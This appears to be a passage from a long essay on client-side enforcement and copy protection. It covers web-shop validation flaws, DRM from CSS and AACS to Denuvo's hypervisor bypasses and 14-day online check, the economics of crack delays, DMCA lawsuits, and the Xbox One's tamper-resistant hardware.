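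Aiming aids are even harder to prevent, because they need only the positions of enemies the player is supposed to see. The program reads an enemy's position, calculates the angle and moves the aim there. The server then receives an ordinary command to turn and fire. It can reject an impossibly fast turn, but it can't distinguish a player's aim from a program's. Habitat avoided the problem by not letting joystick skill decide fights, but a shooting game has to test the player's aim.

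Programs can also carry out permitted actions far more often than a person would. Koster recalls *Ultima Online* players who left third-party programs running overnight to create "black holes" of potion bottles, at a time when players were using heaps of items to overload each other's connections. The developers limited how many items could lie on one tile. Players then used the limit to delete supposedly indestructible shopkeepers by forcing them onto a pile that had reached it. Players can't change a rule on the server, but they can still look for mistakes in it.

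### How often it still happens

The error is still common. GCVE's *Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 285 records under CWE-602. One, from 13 October 2026, concerns a Siemens product whose server did not properly check whether users were allowed to schedule special operations on devices. In WorkExaminer, an employee-monitoring program, only the client checked the result of an administrator's login, so an outsider could obtain every employee's screenshots and keystrokes. Students could insert any scores they liked into a publisher's quiz system. A file-sharing program protected files with a password, but its server gave the download link to anyone who requested a file's details, even if they had not entered the password.

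Leviathan Security's *Client-Side Authorization* traces part of the problem to business programs that companies moved from the desktop to the web. A desktop program might refuse an expense claim above an employee's limit. This could work if the employee had no permission to alter programs on the company's PC, because the company controlled the client. When developers rewrote such programs for the browser, they kept the rule in the client and did not add it to the server, so an employee could edit the rule with the browser's developer tools.

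The count of 285 is an unreliable measure of how common the error is, because it depends on how people label their reports. cve.yack.one's *Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security*, another list under the same label, has only 180 entries. It counts CVEs, the standard public identifiers for individual vulnerabilities. GCVE also includes advisories from the software site GitHub, many of which describe flaws that also have a CVE, so it may count some flaws twice. Both lists include flaws in how Google's Chrome browser enforces its own policies, which have little in common with a shop that trusts a customer's price. MITRE advises careful review before applying the label because it is so broad.

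The list of 180 omits other cases. CISA filed the WinCC OA flaw under CWE-603, MITRE's narrower label for client-side authentication. GCVE's *Use of Client-Side Authentication* lists 50 records under that label. Flaws in a single company's website, like the one at Buy.com, often receive no public identifier. Cart32's hidden price fields do have one, which Debian's *CVE-2000-0136* reproduces, but they are not on the list, whose oldest entry dates from 2014.

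## Copy protection and DRM from DVDs to Denuvo

Web shops could fix their systems by moving checks to a server, but a studio that sells films on disc has no server to move them to. It relies on digital rights management (DRM), technology that restricts what buyers can do with their digital goods.

Biddle and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the customer receives encrypted content with a licence that might let her play a film once or only on three particular machines. Her player must follow the licence and prevent her from separating the licence from the film, removing the encryption and passing the film on, or copying the whole DRM system to another machine.

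Ordinary encryption lets two people who trust each other keep a message secret from a third person who doesn't have the key. With DRM, the recipient is also the opponent, and her player has to contain the key. A stronger cipher doesn't solve this, since she can take the key from the player instead of guessing it. Designers can only make the key harder to find and limit the damage once somebody finds it.

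### CSS on DVDs

DVDs went on sale in late 1996 with the Content Scramble System (CSS). Companies that made hardware players or PC player software licensed keys for it. The cipher was proprietary and its keys were only 40 bits long, so there were about 1.1 trillion possible keys. A computer that tried ten million keys a second would try them all in about 30 hours.

In 1999 a group that included the programmer Jon Lech Johansen broke CSS, and a program called DeCSS let anyone copy a film without its encryption. CSS had no way to revoke a key, and the industry couldn't replace the scheme without making new discs unplayable on the players people already owned. The same break therefore worked on every DVD, including those not yet released.

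The remaining response was legal. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 in principle made it a crime to develop such tools, but the code spread anyway.

CSS lasted about three years, but that is weak evidence of its strength. Biddle and colleagues point out that it was broken very soon after better compression, larger disks and faster connections made sharing films practical. Before then, few people had much reason to break it. They also warn against reading too much into how long other DRM systems of the time lasted, typically months or years, because those systems mostly protected things that few people wanted or that were also sold without protection.

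### AACS and revocable keys

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which arrived in 2006 on the high-definition formats HD DVD and Blu-ray, corrected both of CSS's obvious weaknesses. It used AES, a public and well-tested cipher, with 128-bit keys, which are too long to find by trying every possibility. It also let the industry revoke a compromised player's keys.

Each player had its own device keys, and each disc carried a block of data called the media key block. The player used both to calculate a processing key, which it then used to get the title key that decrypted the film.

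AACS revoked players by changing the block on new discs. Listing a separately encrypted key for every player still allowed would have taken millions of entries, so AACS arranged the players as the leaves of a tree and gave each one keys for many overlapping groups. A new disc needed entries only for groups that together covered every player except the revoked ones. Excluding r players takes at most 2r − 1 groups, so a disc could shut out 1,000 players with no more than 1,999 entries.

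Attackers got the AACS keys without breaking AES. They ran licensed player programs on their own PCs and used debuggers to inspect the memory while a film was playing. They found title keys first, and in January 2007 a website opened with a database of them. In February somebody published the processing key for the first version of the media key block. This key could decrypt every AACS disc released up to that point.

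In April 2007 the AACS consortium revoked the device keys of two player programs, PowerDVD and WinDVD. Their users had to install an update with new keys before they could watch new films. The first discs with the new block were due on 22 May, but attackers had already got past it on 17 May. Later versions had mixed fortunes:

| Version of the block | Released | Known circumvention | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
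| 1 | 18 April 2006 | 13 February 2007 | 10 months |
| 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | 5 days before release |
| 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | 5 days |
| 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | Same day |
| 9 | About 3 September 2008 | 20 March 2009 | 6½ months |
| 12 | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 | 6 months |

The longer intervals at the end may reflect a change in where the dates come from rather than a stronger AACS. The dates for versions 7 and 8 come from users of SlySoft's commercial copying program, and those for versions 9 and 12 come from hobbyists who posted their results on a public forum. SlySoft may have defeated the later versions sooner than the hobbyists did.

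SlySoft also exposed a limit of revocation. The industry can revoke a key only if it knows which one has leaked. When hobbyists published a key, the consortium learned which one to revoke, but SlySoft kept its methods secret and said that revocation would not affect its program.

AACS therefore failed repeatedly rather than once and for all, as CSS had. Each new block made more work for the attackers but did not protect discs already sold, which the old keys still opened. A PC player also could not keep its next key safe, because the owner could run it inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer), freeze the machine, and read all of its memory without the player detecting it. Attackers later used a related method against Denuvo.

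### Denuvo's checks inside the game

Denuvo Anti-Tamper, which Irdeto's subsidiary Denuvo sells to publishers of PC games, dates from 2014. Like the licence check in the drawing program, it binds the software to one machine. When the player first starts a game, Anti-Tamper activates it online for that PC, and the activation normally lasts until the hardware or software changes. It also keeps checking the hardware during play.

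The drawing program made a single comparison, which its owner could find and delete. Denuvo builds its checks into the game's code and translates parts of that code into instructions for its own virtual machine, so an attacker can't simply remove the protection. Antipov's *Почему Denuvo так сложно взломать* describes cracking it as a chain of problems. After an attacker understands one mechanism, hundreds of checks remain, along with branches that lead nowhere.

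This approach has worked better than CSS or AACS did, though its success has varied. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, the first version lasted about a month. An upgrade then held for roughly a year and a half, until crackers caught up in 2017. That autumn, one game was cracked within a day of its release (Schneier, 2017, *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release*). Around 2018, Denuvo added another layer of obfuscation, and cracks again took weeks or months.

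From 2020 to 2025, most protected games remained uncracked. Only two people, known as Empress and voices38, seem to have been trying to crack Denuvo in those years, one after the other. The work required rare skills and a lot of unpaid time, and they had to repeat much of it for each game.

### The layer beneath Windows

In December 2025 a collective called MKDev showed a way to avoid most of that work. It published a demonstration for the game *Persona 5 Royal* that used a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath an operating system and controls its access to the hardware. Other groups soon adapted the method to new releases. It works as follows:

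1. The player turns off some of Windows' security features and installs a driver that Microsoft has not approved.
2. The driver puts a hypervisor between Windows and the hardware, and Windows continues to run on top of it.
3. When one of Denuvo's checks requests information about the machine, the hypervisor intercepts the request and returns the answer that the check expects.
4. The check passes and the game runs, with its protection still in place.

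Tom's Hardware distinguishes this bypass from a crack, which alters the game's code to remove or disable the protection. Biddle and colleagues said that strong binding needs both checking code that is hard to patch and a machine identity that is hard to fake. Denuvo's obfuscation protected the checking code, but the bypass fakes the machine identity, so the attacker has far less need to understand that code.

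A bypass is also easier to reuse than a crack. A cracker has to take each game apart, whereas the hypervisor exploits every game's need to get information from the machine. TechSpot reported that one group, DenuvOwO, was releasing tens of bypasses a day at the height of the wave. The group still had to do some work for individual games. In August 2026, it issued updated bypasses for three titles, according to PlayGround.ru's *DenuvOwO обновили гипервизор-взломы для Crimson Desert Enhanced*.

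Pirates had a working copy of *Resident Evil Requiem* within an hour of its release. PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* reports that a bypass for *Pragmata* appeared two days before the game's launch. On 27 April 2026, a Reddit list of unbroken Denuvo games became empty.

That list came from the crackers themselves, who counted a bypass as equal to a crack. It left out virtual-reality games and, as Techdirt's *With Denuvo Completely Defeated, 2K Turns To Annoying Online Check In Requirement* (2026) points out, games that need an online server connection. The list was therefore complete only for games that a player could run on her own PC.

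The bypass makes users weaken their own computers' security. Early versions required them to turn off almost all of Windows' low-level protections, including Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts a PC. By late April, users only had to disable a feature that protects memory and briefly suspend the check on drivers, but they still had to give strangers' software control of everything on their computers. Some players refused, which kept up the demand for ordinary cracks.

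Irdeto promised stronger versions of Denuvo but said it would not move the protection below the operating system. Denuvo runs as an ordinary application and installs no drivers. Kirigiri, who releases hypervisor bypasses, argues that Denuvo will therefore never be able to detect them properly. Kirigiri has an interest in saying so, and a program can sometimes detect a hypervisor from the small delays it causes. But the hypervisor can alter many of the measurements that such a test uses.

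### The 14-day online check

The next countermeasure relied on a server. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected*, published the day after the list reached zero, reported that Denuvo and the publisher 2K had added a compulsory online check to several games, including *NBA 2K25*, *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns*. VGC's *As hackers say they’ve cracked Denuvo DRM* explains that each game now uses an authorisation token that expires after 14 days, after which the game won't load until the player goes online to get a new one.

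This defeats the usual form of the bypass because a hypervisor can return only answers that its makers know or can work out. They can learn which hardware details a check expects by studying a licensed copy. But if the server signs each token with a secret key, nobody else can produce a valid one. Tom's Hardware says the bypass can't imitate the server's reply.

Some tricks could still get around this. If the game measures the 14 days by the PC's clock, a hypervisor might be able to hold the clock back. A paying customer could also share a new token every two weeks, along with the details of her machine. But she would have to keep requesting tokens from the server, which could detect the pattern and cut her off.

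The check moves only part of the enforcement to the server. The server controls who gets a token, but the code that stops the game from starting without one is still on the player's PC. Tom's Hardware acknowledges that a full crack could remove that code. The drawing program that checked its licence with a server had the same weakness.

Full cracks have since become more frequent. Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*, reports that voices38 released cracks faster over the summer of 2026, and released five on one day in September. Denuvo's lawsuit lists 26 cracked games. One is from 2K, but none is among the three that Tom's Hardware named as having the new check. This is weak evidence that no one has broken the check, because the list was out of date when Denuvo filed it and a cracker may have preferred other games.

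Notebookcheck predicted that the checks would have no effect on piracy because a virtualization layer tricks Denuvo into accepting the machine. That argument applies to the local checks but not to a token that only the server can issue. The site's argument about paying customers is stronger. Many of them could previously stay offline for months if they did not change their hardware, but now they must connect every two weeks, and a failure of Denuvo's servers could lock them out.

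DenuvOwO released bypasses for more than 60 games before breaking up in September 2026 after news of the lawsuit (Sobiraj, 2026, *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*). Others may well keep using its method. Sobiraj mentions a forum user's guess that every release contains the bypass's source code, which would make it fairly easy for others to continue the work. At the end of November, Denuvo still had not identified voices38 (Sobiraj, 2026, *Denuvo versus voices38*).

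### The darknet argument

Biddle and colleagues wrote their paper in 2002, after the failure of CSS and before AACS existed. By "darknet" they mean all the networks and techniques that people use to share digital content, including file-sharing programs and discs that friends copy for each other. Their argument starts from three assumptions:

1. Some fraction of users will have any widely distributed work in a form that they can copy.
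2. Users will copy a work if it is possible and interesting to do so.
3. Fast connections link users to each other.

The first assumption means every protection system will leak popular works, because some users are skilled enough to defeat it or a copy escapes before anyone applies the protection. The other two mean leaked copies will spread. Suppose ten million people buy a film and only one in a million can extract it from the disc. Ten people can then supply everyone else, so it hardly matters that the protection stopped all the other buyers.

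The damage from a leak depends on how well the darknet works. Biddle and colleagues argue that even weak DRM would be highly effective if people shared only within small, isolated circles, because each break would help only a few of them. If copies reached everyone instantly, even sophisticated DRM would be useless. They suggest that the quality of the DRM's design may therefore matter less than whether users can search one global index of pirated works. The file-sharing service Napster kept such an index on its own servers, which courts could shut down. Later networks spread the index across their users' computers.

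CSS and AACS support the argument. Denuvo's record from 2020 to 2025 fits less well, since most of its games stayed uncracked even though millions of people had copies and fast connections. The first assumption requires only "a fraction of users", but doesn't specify how large the fraction is or how long a break takes. During those five years, only one person at a time seems to have been cracking Denuvo games, and that person could not keep up with new releases. The paper allowed for some of this by treating programs as easier to protect than films. Even so, a publisher that earns most of its money soon after release may care more about the delay than about the eventual leak.

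Biddle and colleagues advised sellers to treat the darknet as a competitor. Customers already have to pay for a song they could pirate, and copy protection also makes it less useful than the pirated version, so stronger protection can drive them away. They concluded that a vendor would probably earn more by selling unprotected goods and should compete on "convenience and low cost rather than additional security". They made an exception for goods sold to companies, which mostly try to obey the law. Films were also safer from piracy at the time, because only a determined user would download one when a legal rental cost a few dollars.

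### Streaming as a test

A streaming service follows part of this advice but keeps its DRM. It offers a large catalogue for a monthly fee, and its server is involved every time somebody watches. When a subscriber's app logs in and requests a film, the server checks her account, and perhaps how many other devices are using it, then sends the film in encrypted pieces with the means to decrypt them. If she stops paying, the server refuses her next request.

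The server does not solve the problem that CSS had, because the subscriber's device still has to decrypt and display the film, so she can try to extract the key or record the picture. Pay television and AACS had the same weakness. In 2006 users found that they could copy any frame perfectly by pressing Print Screen in some licensed PC players, without attacking the encryption. Software updates closed that gap, but it shows why recordings of streamed films can still leak. Biddle and colleagues' first assumption holds even when the seller checks every request.

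A server can, however, help the seller trace a leak. The seller hides a different mark in each customer's copy, a technique Biddle and colleagues call fingerprinting. If a copy turns up on the darknet, the mark identifies the buyer. The detector can stay with the seller, so a pirate who tries to remove the mark can't reliably check whether she has succeeded, as she could if every player contained a detector. The main weakness is that customers can collude by averaging several copies, which badly damages the marks. Individual copies also cost more to distribute, and tracing a leak doesn't take the film out of circulation.

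The service's stronger protection comes from the content it has not yet sent. Someone who leaks one film still needs an account to get the rest of the catalogue and next week's releases. This gives people a reason to keep paying even though each title may be available elsewhere for free. They may also pay for convenience, as Biddle and colleagues would expect. The two explanations are hard to separate because streaming offers both advantages.

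A server can protect a game better than a film, because a recording of someone playing a game doesn't replace the game the way a recording of a film replaces the film. A publisher could run the whole game on its own machines and send only pictures and sound, so the player never receives a program to crack. Online worlds already keep part of the game on a server, so pirates would have to build their own server.

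## What a breakable control still achieves

Publishers kept buying Denuvo for years even though any game it protected might be cracked. That makes sense if they didn't need the protection to be permanent. A control that a determined person can bypass may still delay that person and deter others. It may also give its owner useful information or a right to sue.

### What a few weeks' delay is worth

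In a study published in the journal *Entertainment Computing*, William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, estimated the value of delay. He examined 86 games with Denuvo that came out on Steam, an online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

Comparing the sales of cracked and uncracked games could mislead. If crackers prefer popular games, the cracked ones might sell better despite piracy. An ideal experiment would choose the date of each crack at random, and Volckmann argued that events had come close to this, creating what economists call a natural experiment. According to heise online's *Games*, neither a game's price nor its user ratings explained how soon a crack appeared. TechSpot reports that popularity, genre and gameplay made no difference either, provided that crackers were interested in the game at all. Volckmann could therefore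 use games whose protection was still intact to estimate what similar games would have earned if nobody had cracked them.

He also needed sales figures, which most publishers do not release. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, he combined two substitutes, the number of new user reviews on Steam and the average number of active players, using the second only for single-player games.

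The table gives his estimates, as reported in WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024). The last column applies them to a hypothetical game that would earn $50 million if nobody cracked it.

| When the crack appears | Loss of total revenue | Loss on a $50 million game |
|---|---|---|
| In the week of release | About 20% | $10 million |
| Six weeks after release | About 5% | $2.5 million |
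| Twelve weeks after release | Near zero | Near zero |

For this game, holding off the crack for six weeks would be worth $7.5 million, less whatever the publisher pays for Denuvo. A later crack causes a smaller loss because it can affect only sales that haven't happened yet. KitGuru reports an average loss of about 19% of revenue for each week a crack is available. If that proportion stays constant, a total loss of 5% means only about a quarter of the game's revenue (5 ÷ 19) was still to come after six weeks.

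TechSpot reports that Denuvo protected about 15% of average revenue across the whole sample. Volckmann saw little reason to keep it for more than three months, since by then it has few sales left to protect and many players dislike it. Some publishers remove it, though KitGuru says most of them take around a year.

The estimates rely on reviews and player counts, which are only a rough guide to sales. If a crack changes how many buyers write reviews, for example, the estimated loss will be wrong. The crack dates may also be less random than they look, because a sample of 86 games is small enough to hide a moderate pattern, and crackers may respond to something Volckmann didn't measure, such as excitement before a launch.

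The study is also limited because every game in its sample had Denuvo. It can show what a crack costs a protected game, but not how many customers the protection had already driven away. *Studie*, a notice from the Rotterdam School of Management, mentions research there suggesting that games with Denuvo get worse ratings than games without it. A publisher would have to subtract any sales lost this way from the 15%.

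Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* points out that if nothing about a game predicts an early crack, the publisher can't know in advance how long its protection will last. The sample also ends three years before hypervisor bypasses appeared. Those bypasses meant that Denuvo could offer little delay for many new games. But fewer people may be willing to use a bypass than an ordinary crack, so a bypass may cost the publisher less.

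### Friction and careless users

Friction is the trouble a control causes each person who wants to get past it. In the cost model for shared breaks, it is u, each user's own cost. Friction kept some players from using hypervisor bypasses, but it works only while there is no easier way. Once a game has an ordinary crack, the trouble of installing a bypass no longer protects it.

Friction is much more dependable against people who don't want to break the rule. Suppose an employee is about to email a file of salaries to the whole company by mistake, and her mail program shows a warning that the message will go to 3,000 people. She could click through the warning or turn it off in the settings, but she has no reason to, because sending the file would hurt her. In the model, v is negative for her, so breaking the control isn't worth it even if it takes no effort.

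Defaults, the settings that apply unless somebody changes them, restrain people in the same way. A new phone might lock itself after a minute, or a file-sharing program might keep each new folder private. The owner can change either setting in seconds, but most of the benefit comes from owners who never think about the setting and would gain nothing from defeating it.

An imperfect check also works better against mistakes than against attacks. If the mail program's warning catches 99% of misdirected messages, the company has 99% fewer of these accidents. An attacker would look for the 1% that the warning misses, but careless users don't. A test on ordinary users can therefore show fairly accurately how well a control prevents accidents.

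A default can lose this effect if it gets in the way too often. If the warning appears for every message, the employee may learn to dismiss it without reading, and it won't stop her on the day she attaches the wrong file. If it delays work she needs to do, v becomes positive, and she or a colleague will look for a way to turn it off.

### What the server learns from a client's check

Honest mistakes are also part of the reason MITRE advises keeping a check in the client after repeating it on the server. The client's check gives users feedback and saves the server a little work, and it helps to detect attacks by removing innocent errors before they reach the server. Suppose that each day 1,000 of a shop's orders contain a typing mistake and five come from attackers sending impossible quantities. If the browser checks nothing, the server rejects 1,005 orders, and only about one in 200 of them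 is an attack. If the browser catches 999 of the mistakes, the server rejects six orders, five of which are attacks, and six is few enough for someone at the shop to investigate.

These figures are invented, and a real shop would get some false alarms from old browsers and other companies' programs. An attacker can also avoid detection by sending only values that the official client would accept. For example, the shopper who paid $1.76 for a $17.76 item sent an ordinary amount. The server can detect an impossible quantity only if it runs the check too, so a shop that relies on the browser alone would accept all five of the attackers' orders without detecting the attack.

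### The legal force of a weak lock

A copy-protection system can have legal force even when it is technically weak. The 1996 WIPO Copyright Treaty requires its members to provide legal remedies against people who get around copyright owners' technical protections. The United States implemented this requirement in section 1201 of the DMCA, the 1998 law that the film industry relied on after DeCSS, and the European Union did so in a 2001 directive.

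Section 1201 bans getting around a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. It also bans making or distributing tools for that purpose. For measures that restrict what people do with a work once they have access, such as copying it, the section bans only the tools, because ordinary copyright law already covers illegal copying.

The Act protects only measures that "effectively" control access, but it defines the word broadly. A measure qualifies if, in the ordinary course of its operation, people need information or a process authorised by the copyright owner to access the work. Because this test concerns normal use and sets no minimum strength, a measure can still count as effective after someone has broken it.

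Exceptions include encryption research, security testing and making programs work together, and the Library of Congress can add more. US courts have disagreed about whether breaking a lock is illegal when no copyright infringement follows. In a case about garage-door openers, an appeals court found no violation because using the device did not infringe copyright. In several cases about DVDs, courts have held that fair use, the right to make limited use of a work without permission, is not a defence to circumvention.

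Denuvo sued the cracker voices38 in a federal court in California on 14 September 2026 over 26 games. Van der Sar believes it was the company's first suit against a cracker in an American court. Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in any of the games, so it could not sue for infringement. But the DMCA lets anyone harmed by circumvention sue, and Denuvo argued that the cracks damage its business of selling protection. It asked for damages and for an order forbidding voices38 to circumvent Denuvo in any game, including future ones.

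The first visible effect was on the bypass group DenuvOwO, which was not the named target of the suit. News that it had disbanded spread on 27 September, less than two weeks later. A member cited legal action as a concern, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026). Sobiraj traces the news to a member's message that somebody shared on Reddit. The evidence that legal action was the motive is thin, though the timing fits.

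The defendant was less impressed. "Everything will continue as normal," voices38 wrote, as GamesRadar+'s *Facing lawsuit from Denuvo, pirate who cracked the anti-piracy tool* reports. Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*, describes what happened when Denuvo got the court's permission to demand account details from three companies:

- Discord had a deleted username and no email address, phone number or IP address.
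- Reddit handed over nothing and raised eleven objections.
- Valve, which runs Steam, produced records for seven accounts. They had seven different email addresses, and their billing and login data pointed to countries including Germany, Brazil and Kazakhstan.

The name of one of the Steam accounts changed to "[deleted]" on the day the court approved the demands. In late November, Denuvo asked for 90 more days to find the defendant, who had released new cracks in the meantime. In early December, PlayGround.ru's *ARTIFACT выпустили гипервизор-взлом Denuvo для Dragon Quest Monsters* reported that another group, ARTIFACT, had bypassed Denuvo in a new game on its release day.

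Legal action can do more when the cracker's name and address are known. In an earlier case, Denuvo complained to the Bulgarian authorities about a cracker called Voksi. Police took his computers, and he contacted Denuvo to offer a peaceful settlement, according to his own account in PC Gamer's *Denuvo brings legal action against one of its biggest enemies*. Even if Denuvo never identifies voices38, Van der Sar notes, a default judgment could make it easier to get accounts and download links removed. That would make cracks harder to find but wouldn't affect anyone who already has one.

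### The case that only the law matters

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American group that campaigns for civil liberties online, goes further, arguing that DRM technology is "irrelevant" and DRM law "is everything". It argues that companies use DRM because section 1201 lets them stop competitors and critics who have broken no other law. A firm that sold a recorder for Netflix films would be doing much the same as the makers of video recorders did, but it would have to break Netflix's DRM, and Netflix could sue. Breaking DRM commercially can bring five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offence.

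EFF bases this partly on a dispute at the W3C, the web's standards body, which published a standard for DRM in browsers in 2017. EFF had proposed that members promise to use laws like section 1201 only against people who had also broken some other law, such as copyright, so members could still have sued pirates. The film studios, DRM vendors and large corporate members ended the talks and went ahead without the promise.

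EFF's other evidence is Widevine, the DRM system for streamed video that Google bought in 2010. No independent researcher looked at it closely until 2016, when one found that it was trivial to circumvent and always had been. EFF reasons that companies that cared about stopping copies would have paid for an audit much sooner.

The members' refusal to make the promise suggests that they valued the power to sue people who had infringed no copyright. They may also have had a less sinister reason, which was to avoid proving a second offence each time they sued a pirate. EFF's argument about Widevine is fairly persuasive, because streamed films leak anyway and a service has other ways to keep its subscribers.

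Denuvo is harder to fit into this account. Section 1201 applied to the games in Volckmann's sample before and after they were cracked. If only the law mattered, a crack should have made little difference to sales. His estimate of a 20% loss therefore suggests that the technology itself had an effect, if his proxies are sound. EFF's remark that teenagers break DRM in days also doesn't describe Denuvo's better years.

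EFF also says that section 1201 harms security. Companies have used it to threaten researchers who find flaws in their products, despite the exception for security testing. The man who examined Widevine worked in Israel, which doesn't ban breaking DRM. When researchers are afraid to look for flaws, a weak control can appear strong for years. Its owner may then rely on it too heavily, while criminals, who have already accepted the legal risk, are free to find the flaw.

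### When one success is the harm

Delay, friction and lawsuits were worth something to game publishers because a crack costs them less the later it appears, and each additional pirate costs them at most one sale. A breakable control can still be useful if the harm shrinks with time or is tolerable in small amounts.

Some harms are neither. If an attacker publishes a hospital's patient records, one success exposes everyone in them, and a diagnosis can stay sensitive for the rest of a patient's life. An intruder who gets into the control system of a waterworks may need to send only one command. Suppose a control stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts, and that each attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened to the others:

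| Attempts | Average number of successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | More than 99.99% |

This control works well for a shop that loses $20 to each success. After 10,000 attempts, the shop has lost about $200 instead of the $200,000 it would have lost without the control. For the hospital, the same control only delays a disaster that is almost certain to have happened by the 10,000th attempt. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from failures and copy whatever works. After the first success, many of the later attempts would succeed too, so the shop could also lose much more than $200.

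Delay can still help when one successful attack would be disastrous, provided the danger has an end date. A leaked paper can ruin an exam, but the questions are useless to a cheat once the exam is over. If schools receive the encrypted paper a day early, encryption that holds for a week is enough. Delay also helps if the defenders use the time, for example to repair the system the attacker is trying to reach. The law helps less, because the threat of prison may discourage some attackers but a court can't make published medical records secret again.

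Designers can sometimes limit the harm from a broken control instead of strengthening the control. If a bank limits daily withdrawals, a thief with a stolen card can take a few hundred dollars rather than empty the account. Giving each customer a different key can similarly limit the damage when one key leaks. If the harm can't be limited this way, the control has to stop every capable opponent, because a single success does all the damage. It is then safest to keep whatever needs protecting on a server. If it has to be on the opponent's machine, the control must hold for as long as the danger lasts. The main candidate is hardware built to resist tampering by its owner, which has held attackers off for years in some products.

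## Tamper-resistant hardware on machines the user owns

Microsoft used to publish ten "immutable laws" of security, the third of which was that your computer stops being yours once a bad guy has unrestricted physical access to it. In *Hardening With Hardware*, Weston (2018) showed the list at a security conference, added "We aspire to do more", and cited the Xbox One X games console, which has protection against physical attacks. A console maker faces an unusual version of this problem because the person with unrestricted physical access is the customer who bought the machine.

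### How a chip can enforce someone else's rule

The owner of an ordinary PC can usually replace any program on it, including the one that starts all the others. On tamper-resistant hardware, the manufacturer builds that first program and one or more keys into the chip, where the owner would need special equipment to alter them. Secure boot then extends the manufacturer's control to the rest of the software:

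1. When the owner switches the machine on, the processor runs the boot ROM, a small program that became part of the silicon at the factory.
2. The boot ROM reads the next program from storage and uses a key in the chip to check the manufacturer's digital signature on it.
3. If the signature is valid, the program starts. Otherwise the machine stops.
4. That program checks the next one in the same way, and so on up to the operating system and the games.

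Reading the key in step 2 doesn't help the owner, because that key can only verify signatures. To sign a program of her own, she would need the manufacturer's private key.

An old version of the operating system with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the owner might try to reinstall it. To prevent this, the chip contains fuses that it can blow but never restore. An important update blows one, and the chip then refuses earlier versions. Fuses can also keep a count, such as the number of free runs used in a trial program. The owner could reset a count stored on disk by restoring an earlier copy of the disk, but that doesn't repair blown fuses.

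Isolated execution protects a program while it runs. The processor sets aside an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, whose contents no other program can read, not even the operating system. It also encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules.

Remote attestation lets a distant party check what a machine is running. Suppose a server holds a secret that only an approved program may have:

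1. The server sends the machine a random number.
2. The chip computes a hash of the program it has loaded, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The chip signs the hash and the random number with a secret key.
4. The server uses a certificate from the manufacturer to check the signature, and compares the hash with that of the approved program. It also confirms that the random number is the one it sent, so that nobody can replay an old answer.
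5. If everything matches, the server sends the secret in a form that only the approved program can decrypt.

An attestation is harder to fake than the drawing program's network card number, because the owner has to extract a signing key from a chip. The server makes the final decision, but that decision is reliable only if the chip protects the key.

### Twelve years of the Xbox One

Tony Chen, a security engineer on the Xbox team, said in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019) that people had modified every console since the first Atari to play pirated games. He was explaining why nobody had yet done this to the Xbox One, which was then almost six years old.

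3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an account of a talk Chen gave that year, explains that companies sell consoles at a loss and earn the money back on games, so piracy threatens the whole business. Microsoft wanted an attack to cost more than the price of ten games, or about $600, and did not try to make one impossible.

The designers trusted only the console's main chip, whose 28-nanometre structures were too small for an owner to alter at a reasonable cost. The owner could replace any other part with a device that imitated it, so the chip had to treat everything it read from the disc drive, the hard drive and even the working memory as possibly false. It decrypted each game internally and re-encrypted it under a different key before putting it in memory. During start-up, each key was available only at the stage that needed it and then became inaccessible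 until the next start.

The designers also planned for some of these defences to fail. Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the summary of a later talk, calls the console's layers of software "disposable". Microsoft signed each layer separately and changed the keys between versions, so somebody who broke one version couldn't decrypt or run the next. Only the boot ROM lacked this protection, because it never changes.

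The boot ROM had about 19 kilobytes of executable code, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. That was little enough to review thoroughly, so the ROM came much closer than GCOS III to meeting Anderson's requirement that a mechanism be small enough to analyse completely.

The Xbox One went on sale in 2013. In March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated what TechSpot describes as the first public, reproducible break of its hardware defences. He disturbed the chip's power supply during start-up to cause errors as the boot ROM ran. After a successful attack, the console will run any software. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, notes that the attacker can also decrypt games and firmware.

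Semiconductor Engineering estimates that the attack succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts, after a much longer search for the right settings. Pure Xbox reports that it requires several modifications to the console's hardware and works only on the 2013 model, not on the later One S or One X. Microsoft can't repair the flaw because the boot ROM was made unalterable to keep the owner from changing it. The operator of an ordinary server can repair its software without letting users alter it.

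The Xbox One held out mainly because its design raised u, the effort each user needs to take advantage of a shared break. A gamer who wants to use Gaasedelen's discovery has to modify her own console. Downloading a game that somebody else has decrypted doesn't help, because an unmodified console won't run it. A film copied from a disc, by contrast, plays on any computer. Denuvo's protection was also weaker in this respect, since the owner of a PC controls the layer beneath Windows, where hypervisor bypasses work.

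The $600 target would not deter everyone. Somebody who wanted 30 games at $60 each would save $1,800 by pirating them, and would still come out ahead after paying $600 for an attack. TechSpot mentions speculation that somebody may build a chip to automate the attack, which would lower its cost. But Microsoft has largely replaced the Xbox One with newer models, so it would lose few sales to an attack now.

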